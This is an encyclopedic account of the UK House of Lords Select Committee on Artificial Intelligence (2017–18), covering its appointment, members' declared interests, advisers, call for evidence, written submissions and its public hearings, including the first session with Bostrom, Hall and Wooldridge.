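# The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017–18: appointment, members and inquiry

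## How the committee was appointed, and who its members and advisers were

The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the United Kingdom's Parliament. The House appointed it on 29 June 2017 to study what advances in artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for the economy, ethics and society. It had thirteen members, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it. Over roughly nine months it accepted 223 pieces of written evidence, questioned 57 witnesses and visited companies and researchers working on AI. The committee ended when it published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (HL Paper 100), on 16 April 2018.

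A select committee is a group of members whom one House of Parliament appoints to examine a subject and report on it. Its report makes non-binding recommendations, and the Government replies to them. A committee's influence therefore depends a good deal on who sits on it and whom it hears from.

### How the House chose the subject

Most investigative committees in the Lords are standing bodies that the House reappoints every session, the period (usually about a year) between one Queen's Speech and the next. By contrast, the House sets up an ad hoc committee for one inquiry, gives it a reporting deadline, and lets it lapse when the work is done. According to Lords of the Blog (2017), a site where peers write about the House, the Lords used to appoint one ad hoc committee a session and moved to four during the 2010–15 Parliament. One of the four reviews how an existing law has worked.

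The subjects come from the members. Peers send proposals to the Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's select committees; it recommends a few, and the House agrees or refuses. For the 2017–18 session 45 members put something forward, alone or jointly. Lord McFall of Alcluith, who chaired the Liaison Committee, described what happened next in a debate on 3 April 2017, printed in Hansard (2017), the official record of proceedings. At a first meeting his committee cut the list to about ten or twelve, partly by merging proposals that overlapped. Three weeks of negotiation left nine. A second meeting settled on four, of which AI was one. (McFall gave 33 as the number of proposals received and also as the number rejected. Both cannot be right.)

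The Liaison Committee used four published criteria to choose a subject: it should draw on the knowledge of members of the House, complement the work of the House of Commons committees that shadow government departments, cut across departments, and fit into a single session. AI clearly cut across departments, since it affects health, defence, business and schools. It was less clear that an inquiry would complement the work of the Commons, because the Commons Science and Technology Committee had already published a report on robotics and AI in October 2016.

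Nobody in that debate said who had proposed AI as a subject. Clement-Jones later told an interviewer, in CXOTalk's *AI Risks and Opportunities*, that "a number of members" had asked for the inquiry, without naming them. The House of Lords' *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2018) is an uncorrected transcript of a session in which former chairs of ad hoc committees spoke to the Liaison Committee. In it, Clement-Jones complained that the person who proposes a subject cannot chair the committee on it, and McFall replied that this was a convention, not a rule. If the convention was followed in 2017, someone other than Clement-Jones proposed the subject.

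Lord Campbell-Savours, a Labour peer whose bid for an inquiry into national identity cards had failed, criticised the selection process in the April debate. He objected that the Leader of the House, a member of the Government, sat on the Liaison Committee, and he thought the choice could fall to a handful of members who happened to be free that day. McFall answered that a proposal the Leader favoured had also failed, and Lord Hope of Craighead, a Liaison Committee member who belonged to no party, said he knew of no political influence. Lord Filkin made a milder complaint in the 2018 session. He thought that the party managers tended "to play it safe", and he preferred to let the whole House choose. Clement-Jones disagreed, saying that a vote of the House would encourage caution and that the existing system had let new ideas through. The choice of AI does not settle the argument, because the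 subject was new but no party had an old position on it to defend, as several did on identity cards.

### The motions of 27 and 29 June 2017

The Liaison Committee published its recommendations in *New investigative committees in the 2017–18 Session* on 21 March 2017, and the House of Lords agreed to them on 3 April. The Prime Minister then called a general election for 8 June, which delayed the appointments until the new Parliament.

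The House of Lords appointed the committee in two steps. On 27 June it agreed that it was "desirable" to appoint a committee on AI and to have it report by 31 March 2018, but it named no members (Hansard, 2017). On 29 June it agreed a second motion, which created the committee, listed its members and gave it its powers (Hansard, 2017). The committee's remit was to study the "economic, ethical and social implications" of progress in AI and recommend what should be done about them. The second motion did not define AI, so the committee largely used the Government's definition.

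The committee had the same standard powers as the other committees appointed that day. It could appoint specialist advisers, outside experts who help with an inquiry but are not members or witnesses. It could also "send for persons, papers and records", the formal basis for calling witnesses and asking for documents. This power does not always secure the evidence a committee wants. In the April debate, Lord Higgins recalled that a Treasury minister had refused to let officials give evidence to an earlier ad hoc committee on personal service companies.

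The motion also let the committee "adjourn from place to place within the United Kingdom". This meant it could work away from Westminster, but the motion gave it no authority to do so overseas. This limited an inquiry that wanted to learn from other countries' policies, since it had to rely on witnesses and documents at home. The motion also allowed the committee to publish its evidence, and provided for the report to be printed whether or not the House was sitting.

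The House appointed three other ad hoc committees on the same day, with the same deadline. Lord Hodgson of Astley Abbotts chaired the one on citizenship and civic engagement, and Lord Lipsey the one on political polling and digital media. Lord Cameron of Dillington chaired the third, which examined how the Natural Environment and Rural Communities Act 2006 had worked. Each of these committees had twelve members, while the AI committee had thirteen, including one bishop.

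The deadline of 31 March 2018 followed from the practice that an ad hoc committee finishes before the session ends. The session ran into 2019, and the report's cover reads "Session 2017–19", but the deadline did not change. Clement-Jones told the Liaison Committee in 2018 that the work had been "rather breathless", with AI developing during the inquiry. He wanted a little more leeway in such cases, but did not want to abolish deadlines.

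### The thirteen members

Formally, the Committee of Selection, another committee of the House, proposed the names. Baroness Pitkeathley, who sat on the citizenship committee, said in the 2018 transcript that members volunteer and the party whips presumably decide, because each committee has to keep a balance between the parties. The AI committee had such a balance, with four Labour members, four Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats, two Crossbenchers (peers who belong to no party group) and a bishop.

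The interests in the table come from the first appendix to the House of Lords report, in shortened form.

| Member | Party or group | Background | Main declared interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baroness Bakewell | Labour | Broadcaster and journalist | None declared as relevant |
| Lord Clement-Jones (chairman) | Liberal Democrat | Solicitor; his party's Lords spokesman on the digital economy | Partner, DLA Piper (law firm); chair of council, Queen Mary University of London; chair, Ombudsman Services; co-chair, All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI |
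| Lord Giddens | Labour | Sociologist; former director of the London School of Economics | None declared as relevant |
| Baroness Grender | Liberal Democrat | Former director of communications for her party | None declared as relevant |
| Lord Hollick | Labour | Businessman; former head of the media group United Business Media | Director and shareholder, Honeywell International; adviser to and shareholder in We Predict, GP Bullhound and Brands Eye; Royal Society advisory board |
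| Lord Holmes of Richmond | Conservative | Paralympic swimming champion | Chair, Global Disability Innovation Hub; posts in parliamentary groups on assistive and financial technology; events with Apple and Microsoft; report on distributed ledgers produced with support from Barclays and a law firm |
| Lord Levene of Portsoken | Crossbench | Former head of defence procurement and chairman of Lloyd's of London | Chairman, General Dynamics UK (defence contractor) |
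| Lord Bishop of Oxford (Steven Croft) | Bishops | Church of England bishop | Treasurer, All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI; eldest son a co-founder of games companies, including Mediatonic |
| Lord Puttnam | Labour | Film producer | Advisory board, Accenture (Ireland) |
| Viscount Ridley | Conservative | Science writer; former chairman of the bank Northern Rock | Shareholder in an Octopus investment fund; speaking engagement in Mexico |
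| Baroness Rock | Conservative | Businesswoman; former vice-chairman of her party | Non-executive director, Imagination Technologies (until November 2017) and Real World Technologies; senior adviser, Instinctif Partners |
| Lord St John of Bletso | Crossbench | Solicitor and businessman | Non-executive director, Cognosec (cybersecurity) |
| Lord Swinfen | Conservative | Former army officer; co-founder of a telemedicine charity | Chairman, Swinfen Charitable Trust |

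Ridley, St John and Swinfen held three of the ninety-two seats that Parliament kept for hereditary peers after 1999. The committee's thirteen members had considerable experience in business, media and public life. Ridley had trained as a zoologist, but none of the members was an AI researcher, so the committee had to get its technical knowledge from advisers and witnesses.

The members said they worked well together. When Clement-Jones opened the House's debate on the report in November 2018, he thanked them for "such a high degree of unanimity" (Hansard, 2018). He told CXOTalk that they had agreed "100%" on the outcome and that an outsider would have struggled to tell who belonged to which party. Chairs tend to speak warmly of their committees, but the report's ten appendices record no vote or dissent. Lord St John called it the most absorbing select committee of his many years in the House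 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018).

### What a declaration of interest does

A declaration of interests is a published list of the jobs, shareholdings and other ties that bear on an inquiry, so readers can compare them with the evidence and conclusions and judge how much they matter. The chairman, Clement-Jones, declared that he chaired the council of Queen Mary University of London, where Chris Reed, who gave oral and written evidence, was a professor of law. Levene declared that he chaired the British arm of a defence contractor, a position he held while the committee looked into autonomous weapons.

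Declaring a tie did not remove it. The declaration did not oblige Levene to leave the room when weapons came up, or Clement-Jones to hand over the chair when Reed appeared. The published list cannot show whether a tie affected what a member asked or agreed to.

The declarations also depend on each member's sense of what is relevant. Holmes listed a Microsoft demonstration on 25 July 2017 and a speaking engagement at Apple the next day, both within a month of his appointment. Most of his colleagues listed posts and shareholdings but few or no events. They may have attended fewer events or taken a narrower view of what to declare. The entries also give no sums of money, so readers can't tell a large shareholding from a small one. The entries for Bakewell, Giddens and Grender read "No relevant interests declared", which does not mean they had no interests. The Register of Lords' Interests holds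 the full list for every member.

A declaration of interests covers a member's ties but not their opinions. Ridley's book *The Rational Optimist* (2010) argues that trade and innovation keep making human life better. The book is at least as good a guide to how he might approach a new technology as his stake in an investment fund.

### Staff and specialist advisers

Three officials ran the inquiry day to day: Luke Hussey as clerk, Dr Ben Taylor as policy analyst and Hannah Murdoch as committee assistant. Clement-Jones told the Liaison Committee in 2018 that the clerks and policy analysts had contributed greatly to the writing of the report, which he thought "superb". They had also run the committee's Twitter account and, in effect, written the press release, because no communications officer had followed the inquiry from the start.

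The committee had two specialist advisers. Dr Mateja Jamnik, Reader in Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, advised it throughout. Advisers declare interests as members do, and Jamnik listed funding from the university, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (a public funding body) and the Leverhulme Trust. The trust also funds the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of the places the committee visited in Cambridge.

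Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a PhD student at King's College London, advised the committee for part of the inquiry. Her only task was to find out what earlier British governments had done about AI. Her findings are in Appendix 4 of the report, much of which concerns the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort that began in 1983 to strengthen British information technology, including AI. Agredo Montealegre found that Alvey met its technical aims and enlarged the research community but failed to make the industry more competitive, because research that stopped well short of a product was not enough. Its directors had also counted on a second phase, but the Government had expected results from a single five-year scheme and turned down a successor in 1988. The committee wrote that this history had informed its recommendations.

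Professor Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at the University of Oxford, was a witness, not an adviser. According to the report's list of witnesses, he gave oral evidence at the first hearing and also made a written submission.

### The end of the committee and the 2020 follow-up

The report was ordered to be printed on 13 March 2018, eighteen days before the deadline, and was published on 16 April. Parliament's records differ on when the committee ended. The entry for one member, UK Parliament's *Lord St John of Bletso*, gives 13 March as the end of his membership, while the committee's page on the UK Parliament website gives the publication date as the end of the committee. This is most likely because the members' work was over once they had agreed the text.

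An ad hoc committee that has lapsed cannot call a minister back to ask what became of its recommendations. The Government replied in June 2018 and the House held its debate that November, and under the practice of the time there was normally no further follow-up. Several former chairs told the Liaison Committee in July 2018 that this lack of follow-up wasted good work. Clement-Jones asked for the responsible minister to appear before the reconvened committee as soon as the Government had replied, and for a further update after a year.

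He later got something close to it. By March 2019, when McFall next spoke to the House about new subjects, the ad hoc committees had become "special inquiry committees" (Hansard, 2019). A review of the House's committees that reported the same year recommended that the Liaison Committee follow up the special inquiry committees' work. UK Parliament's *AI in the UK* (2020) announced that the AI committee would be the first to have its work followed up. On 14 October 2020, Clement-Jones, Hollick, Rock, St John and the Bishop of Oxford joined the Liaison Committee for three evidence sessions in one morning. Wooldridge gave evidence again in the first session (House of Lords, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020).

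Members declared their interests aloud before asking questions. The Bishop of Oxford, for example, said he now sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. Its chair, Roger Taylor, was due to give evidence in the next session.

The Liaison Committee published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* on 18 December 2020. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the committee called for better coordination of AI policy and for a move from deciding what the ethics of AI should be to building them into systems. The UK Government replied on 22 February 2021 in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Lord Holmes introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords in November 2023 and reintroduced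 it in March 2025.

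## The call for evidence and the written submissions

On 19 July 2017, less than three weeks after the House appointed it, the committee issued a call for evidence, a notice that lists a committee's questions and invites written answers from the public. The House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017) gave people until 6 September to reply, a period of seven weeks that fell mostly in the summer holidays. In the House of Lords notice launching the inquiry, Lord Clement-Jones appealed to "the widest range of people and organisations", including people interested in public policy but not especially in AI.

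### What the committee asked

The call had eleven questions under seven headings. In shortened form, they were:

| Heading | Questions |
|---|---|
| The pace of technological change | 1. What is the state of AI, what explains it, and how will AI develop over 5, 10 and 20 years? 2. Is the excitement warranted? |
| Impact on society | 3. How can the public best prepare for wider use of AI? 4. Who gains most and least, and how can disparities be reduced? |
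| Public perception | 5. Should anyone try to improve public understanding of AI, and how? |
| Industry | 6. Which sectors stand to benefit, and which do not? 7. How can the data-based monopolies of some large corporations be addressed, and how can data serve the public good? |
| Ethics | 8. What are the ethical implications, and how can negative ones be resolved? 9. When is a lack of transparency acceptable, and when not? |
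| The role of the Government | 10. What role should the Government take? Should it regulate AI, and how? |
| Learning from others | 11. What can the UK learn from other countries and international organisations? |

The committee was inconsistent about the length of submissions. On the first page of the call, it told people that they must not exceed six sides of A4. Three pages later, it only "strongly preferred" that limit and asked for a one-page summary with anything longer. It also asked respondents to offer "pragmatic solutions" with practical examples and to explain how they had defined AI. Respondents did not have to answer every question. For example, Koene (2017), in *Written evidence (AIC0208)*, wrote "No comment" under question 7.

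Some of the questions were open. Respondents could say under question 2 that AI was overhyped, and argue under question 10 that the Government should leave it alone. Question 7 was more loaded. The committee asked how to address "the data-based monopolies of some large corporations", which assumed that such monopolies existed and that somebody ought to act. Respondents who thought the big technology companies faced healthy competition had to dispute that premise first.

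Other questions contained milder assumptions. In question 3, the committee treated the spread of AI as settled and asked how the public should adapt to it. In question 9, it assumed that "black boxing", the use of systems whose workings outsiders cannot follow, was acceptable in at least some situations.

The omissions probably mattered more. The word "risk" does not appear in the eleven questions or the notes beneath them, although Clement-Jones spoke of risks when he launched the inquiry. "Safety" appears once, as one of five topics that people might raise under ethics. The committee asked nothing directly about autonomous weapons, AI in healthcare, or who is legally liable when an AI system causes harm, yet its report has a chapter on healthcare and a section on each of the other two subjects.

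People who cared about these subjects had to raise them under one of the listed questions. Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, discussed the possibility of a catastrophe caused by future AI under question 8, on ethics. A specialist who already had something to say could do this, but the question would not have prompted a company or a hospital to raise the subject if it was simply answering the list in order.

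### How a submission became evidence

Respondents filled in an online form, or posted a paper copy to the clerk if they had no computer. The committee asked them to number their paragraphs, to date and sign the document, and to state whether they were writing for themselves or for an organisation. An automatic email confirmed that the submission had arrived. The submission then belonged to the committee, which decided whether to accept it as evidence.

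The committee gave each accepted submission a number with the prefix AIC. It could publish submissions at any stage, without the senders' contact details. It normally put them on its website and deposited them in the Parliamentary Archives. Senders could also publish their evidence once they heard that the committee had accepted it, provided they stated that they had prepared it for the committee. They were legally responsible for the contents of any copy they published themselves.

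The campaign group Privacy International's *Submission of evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee* (Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben, 2017) is dated 6 September, the day of the deadline. The group posted it on 12 October, a day after *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017), in the trade publication AI Business, reported that the committee had put the evidence online.

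The committee did not apply its own rules strictly. Privacy International's copy of its submission (AIC0207) runs to eight numbered pages and has no summary. Koene's submission (AIC0208) is dated 9 and 10 September, after the deadline, but the committee accepted it. If the committee numbered submissions roughly in order of arrival, those from Google (AIC0225) and DeepMind (AIC0234), the London AI company that Google owned, were probably late too.

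### Counting the submissions

The committee accepted 223 pieces of written evidence in total, according to the House of Lords report. In October 2017 it had announced a running total of 207 accepted "to date", in the House of Lords' *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*. Clement-Jones rounded the final figure when he told the House in November 2018 that there had been "some 225 written submissions" (Hansard). Parliament's record of the collected evidence, the House of Lords' *Written evidence volume* (2018), is dated 18 April 2018, two days after the report came out.

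The AIC numbers run up to AIC0248, but the report's list of witnesses contains only 223 different numbers, which matches the committee's total. The committee did not explain the 25 gaps. Most likely, staff numbered submissions on arrival and some were later dropped because the committee refused them or because the sender withdrew them or sent them twice. The position of the gaps fits this explanation, since all but one fall at AIC0186 or below, among the replies to the open call. Many of the later numbers belong to bodies and people that the committee was also hearing in person, such as the Competition and Markets Authority (AIC0245), and it had little reason to refuse their submissions.

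The total of 223 written submissions is also not a count of the people or organisations that took part. Seven academics submitted AIC0029 together. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed for five submissions, two of them jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, another Cambridge centre. Staff from both centres also contributed to Beard's submission, which the report lists under individuals' names rather than the centres'.

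### Who wrote to the committee

Many companies sent submissions. Besides Google and DeepMind, they included Microsoft, IBM, the chip designers Arm and NVIDIA, the online grocer Ocado, and younger firms such as Five AI, which worked on driverless cars. The consultancies Deloitte, KPMG and PwC did so too, as did the employers' body the CBI and the trade association techUK. Amazon, Apple and Facebook are not on the list of submissions.

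Committee members had declared ties to two of the organisations that submitted evidence, Lord Puttnam to Accenture and Lord Hollick to the Royal Society. Clement-Jones's law firm, DLA Piper, did not submit any.

At least half a dozen other law firms submitted written evidence, including Baker McKenzie, Norton Rose Fulbright and Bristows. They had expertise to offer and something to gain. Bristows' *Artificial Intelligence report published by House of Lords Select Committee* (2017) is a notice on its website announcing that Parliament had published work by the firm's robotics team.

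Research organisations that submitted evidence included the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to human survival. Learned societies included the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Royal Statistical Society. UKCRC's *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* came from an expert panel of computing researchers that belongs jointly to three bodies. One of these, the British Computer Society, also made its own submission (AIC0049).

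The campaign groups that sent evidence were mostly concerned with civil liberties. They included Liberty, Amnesty International, Big Brother Watch, Article 19, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy International. The list includes the CBI but no trade union, which is surprising because the committee had named jobs and retraining among the points to cover under question 3.

The governments of Canada, China, Japan and South Korea submitted written evidence, which was useful to a committee that could not travel abroad. The United States government did not submit any. The British Government also submitted evidence (AIC0229), as did regulators, Thames Valley Police and the Children's Commissioner for England.

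The individuals who submitted evidence were mostly academics, though some gave no title or affiliation. A clergyman and a group called the Economic Singularity Supper Club also sent evidence. The range is impressive, and the submissions are a good source of arguments and examples, but they can't be treated as a poll because everyone on the list chose to write.

### Should the Government regulate AI?

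Question 10 drew quite different answers. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben doubted that anyone could regulate AI as such, because it has no stable definition and the same technique raises different problems in different settings. They gave the example of SKYNET, a programme the US National Security Agency reportedly used to rate mobile phone users in Pakistan on how likely they were to be terrorists. A very low error rate would be excellent in advertising, but if SKYNET wrongly flagged just 0.008% of the population, that would still be about 15,000 people.

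They therefore wanted the law to cover the data that goes into AI systems, the data and inferences that come out, and the use of those systems in decisions with serious consequences for people. They thought the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to apply from May 2018, was necessary but not sufficient. Some of its terms were ambiguous, and they asked the Government to support guidance that would settle them in favour of the strongest protection. They also wanted campaign groups to be able to investigate and bring complaints without waiting for a victim to come forward, since people often do not know that a company is profiling them.

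Koene, a researcher at the University of Nottingham's Horizon institute for the digital economy, reported that researchers had repeatedly suggested a neutral or government-linked body whose experts would examine and certify AI systems. The auditors could work under a non-disclosure agreement, so that companies would not have to publish their code or data. He pointed to a paper by Andrew Tutt, "An FDA for Algorithms", whose title refers to the American agency that approves medicines before they go on sale. Koene added that transparency was not enough without some power to challenge a decision.

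Koene's answer to question 9 poses a problem for this proposal. He wrote that many AI systems change as they learn, and that companies reuse the same algorithm in different products with different training data, so there may be no point at which anyone sees the code and data together. An auditor would then struggle to say exactly what the certificate covered. One possible reply comes from a technical standard on algorithmic bias that Koene also described, and whose working group he chaired. Under that standard, using an algorithm outside its stated purpose would invalidate the certification. This limits the problem but doesn't settle how often a system that keeps learning would need a new audit.

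Koene and Privacy International both discussed the software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and both objected to the argument that it was harmless because a judge makes the final decision. A judge may simply follow the score. Koene noted that the GDPR's right to challenge a decision covered only decisions made entirely by algorithms, which would leave out many cases of this kind.

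Beard's submission, written with colleagues from the two Cambridge centres and the University of New Hampshire, deals with catastrophic risk from future advances in AI. Its section on question 10 considers how governments might reduce the danger and how their intervention might make it worse. The other two submissions deal mainly with systems that organisations had already put to use, and do not discuss whether regulation could backfire. Better data protection or a certificate before sale would do little about a danger that arose while a laboratory was still developing a system.

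Submissions also differed on data. Bunz (2017), in *Submission to House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the Government's decisions were vital to creating the data that AI needs, and called for a national strategy to build large, high-quality datasets. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben wanted organisations to collect as little personal data as possible and to use it only for the purpose for which it was collected. These two aims conflict for medical records but are compatible for data about, say, weather or roads.

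### Dozens of definitions

The committee asked for definitions of artificial intelligence and received dozens, both from witnesses and from people who wrote in. Its report displayed them as a word cloud, in which the most common words, including "computer", "human", "machine" and "tasks", were the largest. The committee concluded that no definition was widely accepted, and remarked in a footnote that this was perhaps unsurprising, since there was no accepted definition of natural intelligence either.

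A word cloud shows which words people used, but not how their definitions of AI differed. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben of Privacy International, for example, described AI as systems that can act without specific programming for each step. The committee chose the definition in the Government's Industrial Strategy White Paper of November 2017. That definition covers technologies that can do "tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence", and its examples are translating languages, recognising speech and making sense of images. Expert systems, the 1980s programs that imitated a specialist by following rules people had written in advance, fit the Government's definition much more easily than Privacy International's.

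The committee added only that AI systems today "usually" have the capacity to learn or adapt. It deliberately used the word "usually" to include the older systems, because it wanted a broad view of the field. It considered the term "machine learning", which many computer scientists preferred as more precise, but decided against it, partly because the public knew the term AI better and partly because other methods might become important again.

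Adopting the Government's definition meant that ministers and peers would be talking about the same thing. But the definition came from a White Paper published more than two months after the deadline for written evidence, so people who had replied on time could not comment on it.

The committee also decided that "AI" in its report would mean narrow AI, systems that perform particular tasks, unless it stated otherwise. It set aside artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, because it judged that there had been "little to no progress" towards it, citing Wooldridge's written evidence. This default meaning left out much of what worried the researchers on catastrophic risk. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, pointed out in its blog post *Artificial Intelligence?* that the Future of Humanity Institute had been explicit about long-term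 safety in its written evidence, and urged the Lords to accept the institute's offer of help with policy.

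## The public hearings: 22 sessions and 57 witnesses

The committee started taking oral evidence on 10 October 2017, nearly five weeks after the deadline for written submissions. Oral evidence means the answers witnesses give in person, which Parliament publishes as a transcript with numbered questions. By the end of December the committee had held 22 sessions and heard 57 witnesses. The transcripts fill more than 400 pages of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*.

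### How a session ran

Lord Clement-Jones opened each session with the same short speech, which he called his "rubric". The public could attend, and Parliament broadcast the hearing live and kept the recording on its website. A few days later each witness received the transcript to check for errors. Witnesses could also send further written evidence to clarify or add to their answers.

Witnesses saw most of the main questions beforehand. Members divided these among themselves, and others then asked follow-ups, which could take a session far from its plan. On 17 October, according to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017), a prepared question about ethics led to an argument about whether anyone can define intelligence. Viscount Ridley suggested that intelligence might be like pornography, which an American judge said he knew when he saw.

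Because the hearings could be watched online, later witnesses could also respond to earlier ones. Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the standards arm of the engineering body IEEE, had watched the previous week's sessions and said that the journalists had raised the most intriguing questions. Witnesses who appeared together did not always disagree enough for the chairman, who remarked on 31 October that the committee sometimes had to provoke them into it.

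The committee numbered its questions from 1 to 223 across all the sessions. This differs from the number of questions members asked, because follow-ups were not numbered separately and Q1 was only a welcome and a request for introductions. The committee also accepted 223 written submissions, which is a coincidence.

Most hearings took place on Tuesday afternoons, often two in a row. The table uses the House of Lords report's list of witnesses.

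| No. | Questions | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | The "big picture" | Nick Bostrom (Future of Humanity Institute); Dame Wendy Hall (Southampton); Michael Wooldridge (Oxford) |
| 2 | 9–17 | Media and public understanding | Rory Cellan-Jones (BBC); Sarah O'Connor (Financial Times); Andrew Orlowski (The Register) |
| 3 | 18–28 | Ethics | Konstantinos Karachalios (IEEE Standards Association); Alan Winfield (West of England) |
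| 4 | 29–37 | Legal accountability | Jeremy Barnett (barrister); Chris Reed (Queen Mary); Karen Yeung (King's College London) |
| 5 | 38–45 | Research and development | David Barber (Alan Turing Institute and UCL); Marko Balabanovic (Digital Catapult); Timothy Lanfear (NVIDIA) |
| 6 | 46–54 | Start-ups and investment | Eileen Burbidge (Passion Capital); David Kelnar (MMC Ventures); Libby Kinsey (Project Juno) |
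| 7 | 55–64 | Data ownership and protection | Mercedes Bunz (Westminster); Elizabeth Denham (Information Commissioner); Sandra Wachter (Oxford Internet Institute) |
| 8 | 65–75 | Data and rights | Olivier Thereaux (Open Data Institute); Javier Ruiz Diaz (Open Rights Group); Frederike Kaltheuner (Privacy International) |
| 9 | 76–84 | AI sold to businesses | James Luke (IBM); Kriti Sharma (Sage); Andrew de Rozairo (SAP) |
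| 10 | 85–94 | Consumers and competition | Colin Griffiths (Citizens Advice); Will Hayter (Competition and Markets Authority) |
| 11 | 95–104 | Work and society | Olly Buston (Future Advocacy); Dame Henrietta Moore (UCL); Richard Susskind (adviser to the Lord Chief Justice) |
| 12 | 105–115 | AI in industry | Mark Taylor (Dyson); Joseph Reger (Fujitsu); Paul Clarke (Ocado) |
| 13 | 116–127 | Healthcare | Julian Huppert (review panel for DeepMind Health); Sobia Raza (PHG Foundation); Nicola Perrin (Wellcome Trust) |
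| 14 | 128–142 | Healthcare and patient data | Hugh Harvey (Guy's and St Thomas'); Dame Fiona Caldicott (National Data Guardian); Martin Severs (NHS Digital) |
| 15 | 143–152 | Misuse and cybersecurity | Mark Briers (Alan Turing Institute); Chris Hankin (Imperial) |
| 16 | 153–162 | Military uses | Kitty McKendrick (Chatham House); Noel Sharkey (Sheffield); Mike Stone (formerly Ministry of Defence); Alvin Wilby (Thales) |
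| 17 | 163–171 | Germany | Wolfgang Wahlster (German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence) |
| 18 | 172–180 | Canada | Alan Bernstein (Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) |
| 19 | 181–189 | Education | Miles Berry (Roehampton); Graham Brown-Martin (author); Rosemary Luckin (UCL) |
| 20 | 190–200 | Government policy | Matt Hancock and Lord Henley (ministers) |
| 21 | 201–212 | The Government's AI review | Jérôme Pesenti (BenevolentAI) |
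| 22 | 213–223 | History and public understanding | David Edgerton (King's College London); Peter McOwan (Queen Mary); Sir David Spiegelhalter (Cambridge) |

### Who the witnesses were

Going by the posts in the list, academics were the largest group, with 17 of the 57 witnesses working at universities. Eleven worked at companies or investment firms, and nine came from charities, campaign groups and other non-profit bodies. Another nine came from government, the NHS and regulators, if that group includes Stone, a former official, and Susskind, who advised a judge. Four worked for research or innovation institutes and three were journalists. The other four (Barnett, Brown-Martin, Huppert and Kinsey) don't fit clearly into any of these groups.

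No witness represented a trade union, although members asked about jobs from the first session onwards. Google, Microsoft and DeepMind gave no oral evidence.

Wahlster and Bernstein, the two heads of foreign institutes, each had a session to himself. Wahlster made an impression on Lord Hollick, who later said he had liked Germany's clear focus on using AI to improve the manufactured goods it already made well. Hollick then asked Pesenti where Britain, which also had limited money, should concentrate.

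How the committee chose its witnesses is less clear. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge says that in principle the written submissions come first and help to shape the hearings. He believed that his own submission had earned him his invitation. But the House of Lords list marks 34 of the 57 witnesses as having given only oral evidence. A few of those, including Bostrom, worked for organisations that had submitted written evidence. Even so, the committee must have picked many people for their position or reputation.

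### The first session: Bostrom, Hall and Wooldridge

UK Parliament's *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* (2017) announced the first session for 3.45pm on 10 October, with an hour for three professors, Bostrom, Hall and Wooldridge. Bostrom had written *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about machines that far exceed human abilities. Hall and Pesenti were finishing a review of the AI industry for the Government, but Hall could not discuss it because it was unpublished. Wooldridge had been an AI researcher for 25 years.

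The members had forgotten to declare their interests, and did so as they went along. Ridley's printed declaration mentions a speaking engagement in Mexico. At the hearing he gave more detail, saying that he had flown there to debate with Bostrom, who was now appearing as a witness.

Clement-Jones began by asking about opportunities and risks over the next ten years. Hall said AI was in its fourth or fifth wave, and that this one came from huge amounts of data and much more powerful computers. She expected automation to increase in every walk of life. Bostrom mentioned better search engines and advertising, but also surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hall remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative". They agreed on the limits of the technology. Bostrom said AI was good at recognising patterns and very limited in reasoning, common sense and language. He did not know how far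 the next decade would change that.

They differed most on driverless cars. Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, was fairly cautious and thought ten years might be enough for these to start affecting society. Hall would not guess. Wooldridge, who had the least faith in general AI, made the boldest forecast. He said that "the technology is solved" and that only the roll-out and the social and legal problems remained. He found driverless vehicles on British motorways within five years "entirely plausible" and expected them to be normal within twenty.

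They also differed on jobs. Hall believed that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, though she admitted that this was no help to a truck driver who lost his job. She wanted society to value work that needs empathy more highly, such as caring for the very old. Bostrom doubted that AI would be the main cause of job losses within ten years, since offshoring and online shopping might matter more. He therefore preferred a general labour market policy to one aimed at AI.

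Long-term risk hardly came up, partly because the opening question covered only the next ten years. Ridley raised general AI when he asked Wooldridge about his written evidence, which he took to mean that there had been essentially no progress towards it. Wooldridge described general AI as the dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one in the room. He said, "possibly provocatively", that nobody had made substantial progress towards it. He said all the real advances had been in narrow tasks, such as recognising faces, where a program could learn from many examples of right and wrong answers. He thought general AI was not impossible, but not in sight.

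Lord Giddens wondered whether the obstacle was logical. He cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. The person may answer perfectly without understanding the answers, and Searle held that a computer is in the same position. Giddens thought that understanding meaning required living in the world and knowing a human society.

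Bostrom replied that this was truer of older AI. In the older programs a symbol might stand for an apple, but the computer could not recognise an apple. A newer system learns from many pictures what apples look like, and if it controls a robot it can link that knowledge to handling them. This is a good answer to the complaint that computers have no contact with the world, but it doesn't really answer Searle, who would say that a camera only supplies more symbols.

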